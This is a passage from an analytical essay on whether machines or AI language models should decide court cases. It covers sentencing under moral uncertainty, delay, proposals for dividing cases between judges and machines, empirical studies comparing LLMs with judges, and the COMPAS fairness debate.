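A bigger difficulty lies in the words "properly designed". A computer will apply weights consistently, but somebody has to get the weights right, which assumes that there is a right sentence. Thomsen replies to sceptics that if ethics has no right answers, using the machine can't be morally wrong either. But this overlooks the more ordinary possibility that a range of sentences may be equally just. For a certain burglary, two days and twenty years might both be unjust, while anything from two to three years is fine. If a judge picks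 two years and the program picks two and a half, neither is closer to justice. The program might still treat similar burglars more alike, which is a real advantage but a different one from finding the right sentence.

Even if there is a right answer, philosophers disagree about which theory gives it. Thomsen suggests weighting each theory's recommendation by how likely the theory is to be true. In his example, one theory has a 45 per cent chance of being right and recommends 30 days in prison. A second has a 30 per cent chance and recommends 180 days, and a third has a 25 per cent chance and recommends 135. The weighted average is about 101 days.

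He says that this simple version assumes every theory counts departures from its recommendation equally and in proportion to their size. In fact, that assumption leads to a different method. For each possible sentence, we multiply the number of days by which it misses each theory's recommendation by the chance that the theory is true, then add up the results. The sentence with the lowest total is best.

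| Sentence | Every day of error counts the same | Every day too many counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71 | 71 |
| 101 days | 64 | 96 |
| 135 days | 61 | 108 |

If a day too many is as bad as a day too few, the best sentence is 135 days. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best sentence is the average, 101 days. On many theories, as Thomsen notes, too much punishment is worse than too little. If each day too many counts double, the best sentence falls to 30 days. The best sentence therefore depends on how errors are weighed, even when the probability assigned to each theory stays the same.

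Somebody would have to choose between those columns, and Thomsen worries most about who that would be. In some countries, politicians win votes from a public that knows little about sentencing by promising harsher sentences. Criminologists call this penal populism, and judges soften its effect by using their discretion. If those politicians controlled the program, it would apply their policy in full. Thomsen concludes that machine sentencing may be desirable in principle, but that we may still be obliged not to try it.

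This seems to conflict with Huq's account of the American guidelines, in which judges' freedom made sentences more unequal, but both could be right. Suppose a program gives every burglar three years, while judges give between one and three, depending on the judge. The judges are less consistent, but no burglar is worse off with them. Someone who values equal treatment above all should still choose the program, while someone who thinks three years is far too long should choose the judges. In a country where judges are harsher than politicians, the argument from penal populism would favour the program.

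### Late answers and missing claims

Comparisons between judges and machines usually include only the cases that courts decide. If a customer refuses to pay a builder £8,000 over a complaint about the tiles, and suing would take two years and cost £5,000 that the builder can't recover, he may give up. He loses the money just as he would if a judge wrongly dismissed his claim, but no judge's error rate includes his case.

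Suppose 100 builders have good claims. Forty of them sue, and human judges get 38 of those cases right. If a free machine could decide each claim in ten minutes, all 100 might sue, and the machine might get 85 right. It would be less accurate than the judges, at 85 per cent against 95, but more than twice as many builders would get paid. Delay can therefore be a reason to use a machine even if it decides each case slightly worse than a judge would.

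Volokh thinks much of the public's hostility to the legal system comes from its cost and slowness, and he suspects that cheap, quick decisions would overcome people's unease about machine judges. Such decisions would also attract bad claims, however, and a customer who owes nothing could lose £8,000 in ten minutes. More judges or simpler procedures would reduce delays too, so a government that has underfunded its courts should compare the cost of fixing them with the cost of using machines before it blames human judging for the delay. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) tells trial lawyers that overburdened courts will probably find machine drafts irresistible. He may well be right, but courts could adopt the drafts to relieve their workload whether or not the drafts are good.

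Delay matters most when the sum in dispute is small and most of the harm comes from waiting. It can also matter in criminal cases, if the defendant is in jail awaiting trial, but he has much more to lose from a quick mistake.

### Who decides what "better" means

We can't tell whether a judge or a machine decides better without a standard for a good decision. Where the facts don't provide one, as with the deduction from the cyclist's damages, the result of any comparison depends on who grades the decisions.

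Volokh accepts that evaluators who care most about the wording of statutes would choose a different program from those who care most about economic efficiency. He is content for elected politicians to sit on the panel, or for voters to elect experts to it, and he would repeat the competition every three years or so. He says giving politicians this role would not be new, since they already choose judges in the United States.

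But software would give politicians far more control over how courts decide. A president who appoints a human judge has to guess how she will decide cases ten years later, and judges sometimes disappoint the people who appointed them. With software, politicians could run a thousand test cases in advance, reject every program that gave an answer they disliked, and install one that passed in every courtroom in the country. That program might then decide cases exactly as they hoped, which is undesirable in a court that hears claims against the government.

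Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, would have the legislature set the standard. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. Judge.AI could also give people an opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this system.

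A statute's wording doesn't always settle the result. The phrase "just and equitable" leaves the courts to decide the cyclist's deduction. Parliament could replace the phrase with a table that a machine could apply without mistakes, but that would be a further step towards the codified justice that Re and Solow-Niederman describe.

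## The case for dividing decisions between humans and machines

Many people would let a machine decide a parking fine but not whether a child goes into care. Those who want to divide the cases think both reactions are sound. They can defend this view without proving that machines should never judge or that a better result always justifies using one, but they have to say which decisions to leave to machines, and none of them has found that easy.

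### From pensions to life support

In his Oxford lecture of November 2024, Vos arranged decisions along a range. At one end he put mechanical sums, such as the amount of a pension, an injured person's lost earnings or her damages. He thought people would become fairly relaxed about machines doing these, because the algorithms would be fairly transparent and the savings in time and money very large. More complex legal advice and decisions went in the middle. At the far end he put four decisions that he called peculiarly human:

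- whether to take a child from its parents
- whether to switch off a life support machine
- whether to treat a murder less seriously because provocation caused severe emotional distress
- what sentence to pass when the defence offers emotional mitigation

These depend on empathy, and Vos thought most people would find it inconceivable to let a machine make them, or perhaps even help.

His point about transparency holds for a published pension formula but not for a large language model, so even for the most mechanical decisions, people might be comfortable with one program and not another.

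Vos named three factors that should determine where along the range courts may use AI: people's confidence in the technology, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights. The first two are of limited help. He suggested that people trust the algorithms governments and companies use partly because they believe they can go to court if an algorithm treats them unfairly. That trust may not extend to an algorithm that replaces the court. Using a machine would save money at both ends of the range, since a judge's time is expensive in a life-support case too. Vos feared that economic pressure would push people into accepting machine decisions even in cases unsuited to them.

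The remaining issue is ethics, and Vos admitted that he couldn't say which decisions belong in which category. He tentatively suggested a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that need empathy, but recognized that somebody would have to decide which decisions those are. Even a mechanical calculation can upset people, as when an injured pedestrian gets less than she expected.

Six months later, in a speech at Durham University, Vos (2025) said he had perhaps been too unequivocal in claiming that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives. Others had persuaded him that some people, though certainly not all, may prefer a machine because it takes the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He recalled a school debate in which the prevailing view was that the public would never put up with speed cameras.

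A father who believes that family judges favour mothers might want less of the judge's emotional response, and so might a mother who expects the judge to dislike her accent. But this concession undermines the range more than Vos acknowledged. If decisions belong at the far end because people won't accept them from a machine, then which decisions belong there will change as opinions change, and may differ between two people in the same case. One parent may want the machine while the other wants a judge, and their daughter may be too young to have a view.

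Vos also said that in cases about children or the end of life, whether society accepts the outcome may matter more than whether the court reached the right answer. He may be right, but then we need evidence of what people accept, and a judge's sense of public opinion isn't very good evidence.

### Kettles, taxpayers and small claims

The proposals of 2026 mostly start with the easier decisions. The recommendation from Le Club des Juristes, which Vos said had bolstered his views, covers compensation litigation in general, not just personal injury. However, it refers only to the "use" of algorithmic systems, which could mean a tool that suggests a figure to a judge, so it supports machine advice better than machine decisions. In Sydney in August, Vos added another candidate, the valuation of shares in disputes brought by minority shareholders.

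Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also focuses on small claims, but for a different reason. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium claims, because people without lawyers can now get AI to draft a passable claim for almost nothing. The software takes seconds to draft a claim that court staff and judges need far longer just to read. Ten years ago the civil courts in England and Wales made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The surplus disappeared in the pandemic, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund the extra work while the criminal courts have such a bad backlog. He also rules out raising court fees to keep people away. Using AI for summaries and research would speed things up, but not nearly enough.

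Briggs asks whether AI should replace judges, and for which cases. He calls this a "democratic question" because the answer depends on what the public wants, or will accept and pay for. He thinks judges shouldn't decide whether they or robots settle people's disputes, because judges have an obvious interest in the answer. Briggs admits he would like to preserve his own usefulness.

Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, home or access to their children, or could ruin them financially. He expects the threshold to be hard to define and to shift over time. He bases his guess on discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years ago, long before the public could try a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what taxpayers want now.

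A survey or a vote could improve on the guess, but most taxpayers will never be a defendant at a sentencing hearing or an appellant in an asylum case, and people seeking asylum usually can't vote. A majority might save money by giving machines the cases that affect other people. The public has a good claim to make the choice, but perhaps within limits that a majority can't easily remove, such as those in human rights law.

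Hilborne (2026, *Sales*) reported in November that Lord Sales, the Supreme Court's deputy president, had suggested several areas where courts could experiment with AI. Parties might agree to let AI determine a particular class of dispute. AI might also decide cases at first instance in specialist fields such as planning, regulation and welfare, if a human court could review the result. Lord Sales thought low-value civil disputes were another obvious possibility, but called more serious criminal proceedings "plainly a very different matter".

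Sales's suggestions rest on different reasons. Two companies could agree to let a machine decide a £5 million dispute. A court can review a planning decision, but making one often takes a lot of judgment about what a street should look like. A refund claim qualifies because the sum is small. The most cautious trial would combine all three safeguards, using small claims in which both sides agree to the machine and the loser can go to a judge. But if it went well, nobody would know which safeguard was responsible or which ones courts could drop.

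Vos expects people to come to accept machine resolution of small disputes at first instance "on economic grounds", according to Legal Futures' *Vos*. But people can accept something on economic grounds without wanting it, as some shoppers accept self-checkout tills but would still rather have a cashier.

The existing comparison is eBay, which has 60 million disputes a year and, Vos said in August, decides them within 24 hours. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reported that he uses the example to argue that "one size does not fit all", and that many people prefer a fast decision from a machine when little money is involved.

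The eBay example shows that a machine can handle huge numbers of small disputes without a public revolt, but not that people would accept the same thing from a court. eBay's users chose to trade there, they usually risk only the price of one purchase, and they can still sue. The figures also don't measure how often the machine is right. If it were wrong in 1 per cent of the nine in ten disputes that it handles alone, it would make 540,000 mistakes a year, and a court would have to answer for that many even if each was small.

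### Six tests

Cases differ on at least six scales, and a case can be near the top of one and the bottom of another. Vos, Briggs and Sales all talk as if there were a single scale, with simple or small cases at one end and grave ones at the other.

Briggs's kettle example and Sales's low-value disputes are both based on how much money is at stake. Vos did not pick injury damages for that reason, since damages for a serious brain injury can run to millions of pounds and may have to pay for a lifetime of care. A small claim can also matter to many people besides the parties. If a £40 dispute depends on an unclear sentence in a contract that a phone company uses with a million customers, far more than £40 is at stake.

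Sales treats serious crime differently because liberty is at stake. Liberty also comes first on Briggs's list, but he adds homes and children, because a person can lose either without going to prison or losing much money.

Decisions at the far end of Vos's scale involve discretion. In Durham, Vos said experiments had shown that machines can give equally compelling reasons for a positive or a negative decision in a range of types of case. If so, a machine's persuasive draft is a poor guide to which of two lawful outcomes a court should choose. But judges also use discretion in minor matters, such as whether to excuse a litigant who broke a procedural rule.

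These speakers say surprisingly little about disputed facts. If a seller says a kettle worked when she posted it and the buyer says it never did, very little money is at stake and the judge has almost no discretion, but must still decide whom to believe. The American Arbitration Association's documents-only AI arbitrator avoids some of this difficulty.

Reversibility is how fully a later decision could correct a mistake. Switching off life support is an extreme example of an irreversible decision. Sales relies on reversibility when he suggests letting machines make decisions that a human court can review, although a review helps only if it comes in time to prevent or undo the harm.

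Unlike the other factors, volume concerns the court's workload rather than the case. Vos estimates that about 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, including arguments about eBay purchases. He warned in April that where courts have large numbers of cases, the pressure to use machines may lead people to give too little thought to whether machines suit the type of case.

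### Six cases

Six invented cases show how far these tests disagree.

- A customer wants a £40 refund because a parcel arrived six days late. The tracking record settles the date, and the shop's terms promise a refund.
- A driver admits causing a crash, and a court has to value a factory worker's back injury. The doctors agree about the injury, and the award will be about £300,000.
- A landlord wants to evict a tenant over £2,400 of unpaid rent. She says she paid part of it in cash, and the judge can evict her only if that would be reasonable.
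- An asylum seeker appeals because the government doesn't believe that the police in his country tortured him. If the judge believes him and thinks he is still in danger, the law leaves almost no choice about protecting him.
- A burglar pleads guilty, and the judge can choose anything from unpaid work to three years in prison.
- Separated parents each want custody of their daughter, and each accuses the other of drinking.

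The table shows which decider each test would favour if it were the only test. The entries are rough, and several are open to dispute. Valuing the factory worker's pain, for example, involves some discretion, but much less than sentencing the burglar.

| Case | Money | Liberty | Discretion | Disputed facts | Reversibility | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-delivery refund | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
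| Injury damages | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Eviction | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Human | Machine |
| Asylum appeal | Machine | Human | Machine | Human | Human | Machine |
| Burglary sentence | Machine | Human | Human | Machine | Human | Machine |
| Child custody | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Human | Machine |

The tests give the same answer only for the refund. A court that considered only money would let a machine imprison the burglar and choose the girl's home, but would have a judge decide the back injury case. This is almost the reverse of what Vos intended. A court that considered only liberty would give the asylum seeker and the burglar a human judge but leave the tenant and the girl to a machine.

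The asylum appeal depends on a disputed fact, whether the man is telling the truth, and leaves the judge little discretion once that is decided. The burglar has admitted what he did, so the judge's work is almost entirely to choose the sentence. Someone who distrusts machines to assess witnesses should therefore worry more about the asylum appeal, while someone who distrusts them with moral choices should worry more about the burglar's sentence.

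Eviction and child custody have identical entries, but Vos seems to separate them. He put taking a child from its parents at the human end, and said in December 2025 that many property disputes could suit machines, as Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reported. He left open whether people would want a machine to decide their right to stay in their home, and called that conversation more urgent than many imagine. Vos (2025) also predicted in *Innovations in the Housing Sector* that contested eviction cases would increase after May 2026, when landlords in England were due to lose the power to evict tenants without giving a reason. Cases in which people could lose their homes may therefore be among those that courts feel most pressure to speed up.

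"Property disputes" is too broad a category to assign entirely to machines or to judges. Vos thinks AI is ideally suited to sorting out payment records in a rent dispute, and he is probably right. If a tenant says she paid some of her rent in cash, a machine could work out that she owes £1,600 if she did and £2,400 if she didn't. A judge would still decide whether to believe her and whether to evict her. Dividing the work within a case in this way is often more sensible than arguing over whether a machine or a judge should decide the whole case.

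### Putting the tests together

A court that used all six tests would need a rule for combining them. If one test in favour of a human were enough, judges would keep every case except the refund, and the courts would save little time on the rest. If the court counted the tests, four of the cases would tie three to three. It could leave out volume, because a long queue doesn't make a case more suitable for a machine, and those four would then go to a human, three to two. But a count gives every test equal weight, and few people would consider £40 as important as three years in prison.

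Sorting the six invented cases by reversibility alone gives the same division, with the machine deciding the refund and the injury damages and a judge deciding the other four. If the machine values the back injury £50,000 too low, a court can order the driver's insurer to pay the difference with interest. Nobody can give the burglar back a year in prison, and the tenant can't easily have her flat back once another family has moved in. Six cases can't prove a rule, but reversibility looks like the best single test. Its one large weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the mistake and on an appeal that can correct it.

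Somebody also has to sort the cases before anyone decides them. A clerk can see from a claim form how much money the claimant wants, but she often has to read the papers to learn how much the two sides dispute or how much discretion the judge will have, and that reading uses up much of the time saved. If software does the sorting, a machine has already made an important decision. Courts will therefore be tempted to sort by money, which is the easiest test to apply but gave the strangest results here. Legislators could do better with narrow categories, such as late-delivery refunds or injury claims in which the defendant admits blame, plus a way to send unusual cases to a judge.

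### When £400 is a lot of money

One objection to starting with small claims is that a rule based on the size of the claim treats rich and poor alike, even though a small sum can ruin a poor person. Suppose a machine wrongly orders two people to pay a garage £400. One has £20,000 in savings and can easily pay. The other has £30 left at the end of each month, so she pays the garage instead of her landlord, falls behind with the rent, and faces eviction a few months later.

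Briggs's wording deals with this better than Sales's, because whether £400 means financial ruin depends on who has to pay it. But a court would have to check people's finances before choosing whether a human or a machine should decide the case. English courts could do this, since they already check the income and savings of people who ask for help with court fees, though it would mean more forms and some delay.

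Poverty can also be a reason to use the machine. A cleaner whose employer has withheld £400 of her wages may need the money for this month's rent. If she has to wait ten months for a judge to rule correctly in her favour, she may lose her home first. If courts sent every case involving a poor person to a human judge, the people most harmed by delay would wait the longest.

The objection is therefore much stronger when made on behalf of the person who has to pay than the person waiting for money. A possible compromise is to let the machine decide who owes the £400, but require a human official to approve enforcement if the debtor says that paying would make her lose her home or leave her unable to buy food. The cleaner would get her order at once, and a large employer could hardly claim hardship. An official would review the case of the woman with £30 a month to spare before the bailiffs came.

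This would not help everybody. Some people pay as soon as an official letter arrives because they are frightened or don't know they can object, and a few of them won't owe the money. People also pay out of fear when a human judge wrongly orders them to, but if a free machine brings in many more claims, it could send out many more of those letters.

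## How well machines and judges decide

Researchers can test the claim that machines decide better than judges only for some decisions. They can check predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court, and decisions that depend on a clear rule. If a rule says that the place of a car crash determines which state's law applies, anyone can see whether a judge followed it. Researchers can't check criminal sentences this way, so a study that claims to measure their accuracy has to use a substitute for the right answer.

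### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). The judges had 55 minutes to decide the appeal, which was a real case from an international war crimes tribunal, using briefs that the researchers made up.

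Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either more or less sympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and an earlier decision either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

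GPT-4o did the opposite. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students in the same experiment. To make GPT-4o act more like a judge, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another attempt explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the language model Claude drafted and they edited. GPT-4o still treated the defendant's character as irrelevant.

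Posner offered a plausible explanation in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judges' published opinions. The judges in the experiment wrote as if precedent had guided them, although it made no measurable difference to their votes. A model that learned from opinions like theirs would follow precedent, as judges claim to do.

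Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge, because it decided like the students and hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, wrote in the *ABI Journal* in August 2025 that this argument had made them laugh. The argument isn't very strong. Students may be bad at running a courtroom and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable, and whether judges *should* ignore it is more a question of mercy than of accuracy. The experiment is also small, with about eight judges for each version of a single case. And because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, a judge who didn't follow it had not necessarily made a mistake.

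### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a case with clearer right answers. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both drivers were from the other state.

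Half of the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half placed the judge in South Dakota, where courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the facts made the injured person or the driver being sued more sympathetic.

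Klerman and Spamann (2024) reported that judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time in both states, though some other models made mistakes.

The Wyoming result is probably the best evidence that a machine can beat judges at a task researchers can score. The rule is clear and the judges had nearly an hour, but almost a quarter of them still got the answer wrong. In a real court they would usually have had a law clerk to research the question, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, although many judges around the world have no such help.

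The South Dakota result is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A perfect score shows that the model's answers matched the researchers' reading of South Dakota law, which may well be the best reading but isn't the only defensible one.

Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges. Their study, by a team similar to the one behind *Judge AI*, used a larger group of judges and a car accident case. *Judge AI*'s contrast between sympathetic human judges and an unsympathetic machine comes from 31 judges and one war crimes case. Perhaps judges feel less strongly about a car accident than a war crime, or perhaps the earlier effect was partly due to chance.

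### Sentences with no right answer

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The models and judges sentenced the same two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges' own sentences were, so the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

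The finding on consistency is solid, but it comes from only two cases. The finding on accuracy uses the average sentence as a proxy for the right one, which the researchers admit nobody knows. A model that comes closer to the average is not necessarily closer to every plausible right answer, although they argue that it is. Suppose five judges give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. Their average is 4 years, and a typical judge misses it by 1.2 years. A program that always gives 5 years misses it by only 1, so it counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence was 2 years, the judges were off by 2 years on average and the program by 3.

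*JusticeAxis* (2026), a newer benchmark from October, uses a different standard. It sorts each answer by whether it is closest to a sound judgment, a rigid application of the rules, or discretion without a proper legal basis. GPT-5.6's answers were closest to a sound judgment in about 94 per cent of cases and to a rigid application of the rules in about 5 per cent. By the benchmark's standard, GPT-5.6 got the sentence right in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 68 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 29 per cent.

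So the rigidity that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o may not be permanent, and a court that bought a cheap model could get much worse results than those reported for the best models. The scores still depend on the benchmark's definition of a sound judgment, so a judge with a different view of punishment could score badly without making a mistake.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against what seemed fair in the particular case. The models mostly applied whichever one the instructions mentioned, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the rules when told to do justice. If newer models still behave this way, whoever writes the instructions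 for a court's software will determine the outcome of many cases without reading them.

### The trouble with agreeing

Consistency is the machines' most dependable advantage. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' answers to a set of hard legal questions mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied far less.

People usually count a program's consistency as a virtue, and it is one when two burglars have similar records. But a consistent program also repeats its mistakes. If a hundred judges sentence a hundred burglars, some will be too harsh and others too lenient, whereas a program that is six months too harsh will be so in every case. But someone who spots the program's mistake can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a hundred judges.

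Different models also tend to favour the same side. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on real cases that had split the judges who heard them. GPT-4o sided with the winning party about 54 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 about 53 per cent. These scores are reasonable, since the judges disagreed too and the researchers expected a good model to score only slightly above 50 per cent. But the two models agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. A court that asked several models for their opinions, as Vos described, might therefore mistake a shared bias for confirmation. In his lecture, Posner said he wants a human to "flip the coin" in close cases "so we can argue about it".

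Good reasons don't guarantee a good prediction either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people graded the reasoning that a model gave in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 graded answers, the correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model had predicted the court's decision was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a problem for Volokh's competition, in which a program wins by writing persuasive opinions, though a comprehensive opinion isn't quite the same as a persuasive one. The study also used language models as graders. They agreed with each other much more than the human graders did, but their agreement didn't reflect what the humans thought. Replacing Volokh's panel of retired judges with software would therefore make the panel more unanimous but perhaps worse at judging.

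*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice paper, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 identified dates, parties and procedural steps with over 97 per cent accuracy. Its draft judgments were weak on substance but could look professional to a non-expert. Newer models would presumably do better, but a bad judgment that looks right would still be more dangerous than an obviously bad one.

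Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) are unconvinced by this whole line of research. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, they argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for narrower jobs such as working out what a word in a contract means.

### Predicting who will miss court

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not their race, to predict who would miss court. New York law at the time required judges to base bail on that risk.

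If a judge jails someone whom the program would release, nobody finds out which of them was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. The researchers could guess from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have released those defendants because of something that isn't in the file, such as a brother in the public seats who promised to drive the defendant to court.

Kleinberg and his colleagues found a way around part of this problem. Some judges are much more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it rates riskiest, leaving 80. All 80 were actually released, so the researchers know how many missed court and don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If fewer of them missed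 court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge. But the method can only test a program that is stricter than the most lenient judges. It can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom every judge would jail.

The program did well on this test. In a wider simulation, which required some guessing about jailed defendants, it could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailings by up to about 42 per cent with no rise in missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

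This is strong evidence that the program predicts better than the judges did, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a city adopted it. The program did not decide anyone's bail, and judges who see its scores may not follow them. A judge may also have good reasons to release a risky defendant, for instance if the defendant is the only person looking after two small children.

### COMPAS and the meaning of fairness

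COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, looks less impressive. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their age, sex and criminal record. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

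When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers about each defendant, the crowd was right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. These scores are low, since somebody who predicted that no defendant would reoffend would have been right more than half the time.

Dressel and Farid gave the participants a big advantage over judges by telling them after every answer whether they were right. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and found that people did worse than the tool when they got no feedback. Judges get very little feedback, since they may never hear again about a burglar they released and can't know whether it was necessary to jail another.

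The bigger dispute about COMPAS concerns race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American news organisation, looked at defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend. COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants in this group as medium or high risk, but only 23 per cent of the white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

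Both sides were broadly right about the numbers. An invented example with 100 people in each of two groups shows how this can happen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 75 | 25 |
| How many of those reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| People the tool labels low risk | 25 | 75 |
| How many of those reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
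| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| How many of those the tool labelled high risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

A high-risk label means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups, which is the company's measure of fairness. But a person who would not have reoffended has a 60 per cent chance of getting that label in group A and a 14 per cent chance in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint. The difference arises because more people in group A reoffend, as the first row shows, so the tool labels more of that group high risk, and some of those labels are wrong.

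The developers could label fewer people in group A high risk until the figures in the last row were equal. A high-risk label would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group, so the tool would fail the company's measure instead. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that no tool can satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

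The proof applies to people too. A judge who sorted defendants into the same two groups would face the same conflict, but judges don't publish risk labels, so nobody can draw up the table. Software at least makes the problem visible. It can't determine which measure a court should prefer, and I doubt statisticians can either, because the choice is between protecting people from wrongful suspicion and keeping the scores reliable.

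The table also depends on its first row being accurate. Researchers usually count people as reoffenders if police arrest them or prosecutors charge them again. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way, so even a program that predicted arrests perfectly would be unfair to them.

### How far judges disagree

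How good a machine's decisions look depends on the judges it would replace, and judges can disagree widely about the same case. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same 20 case files to 50 federal judges in New York and neighbouring states. In one extortion case, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison, and the harshest chose twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Differences between offenders can't explain the gap, because the judges read identical files. The study predates the federal sentencing guidelines, which Congress ordered partly because of findings like this one.

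Asylum decisions also vary widely between judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared immigration judges who heard Colombian asylum cases in Miami. One judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of applicants and another to 88 per cent. The judges heard different applicants, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between the cases, but it's hard to believe that one judge got nearly all the honest applicants. A machine that is merely consistent might be a large improvement for applicants whom the government doesn't believe, or it might be as strict with everyone as the judge who granted asylum to 5 per cent.

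Outside events can also affect sentences. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* describes research on French criminal courts, where jurors help choose the sentence. Sentences were 26 days longer on average for each crime story on the previous evening's television news, and 40 days shorter after reports about judicial errors.

The most famous study of outside influences on judges is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who ran parole hearings. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a meal break. People who favour machine judges like this study, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) still cites it among the evidence on outside influences.

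The size of the effect should have made people suspicious. If hunger could cut a judge's rate of favourable rulings from 65 per cent to almost nothing in a couple of hours, we would expect to notice similarly large changes in decisions at hospitals and schools every day before lunch.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the order of the cases wasn't random. The parole board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and it usually heard those without a lawyer last. Prisoners without lawyers won parole much less often, so the success rate would fall towards the end of a session even if hunger had no effect on the judges. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

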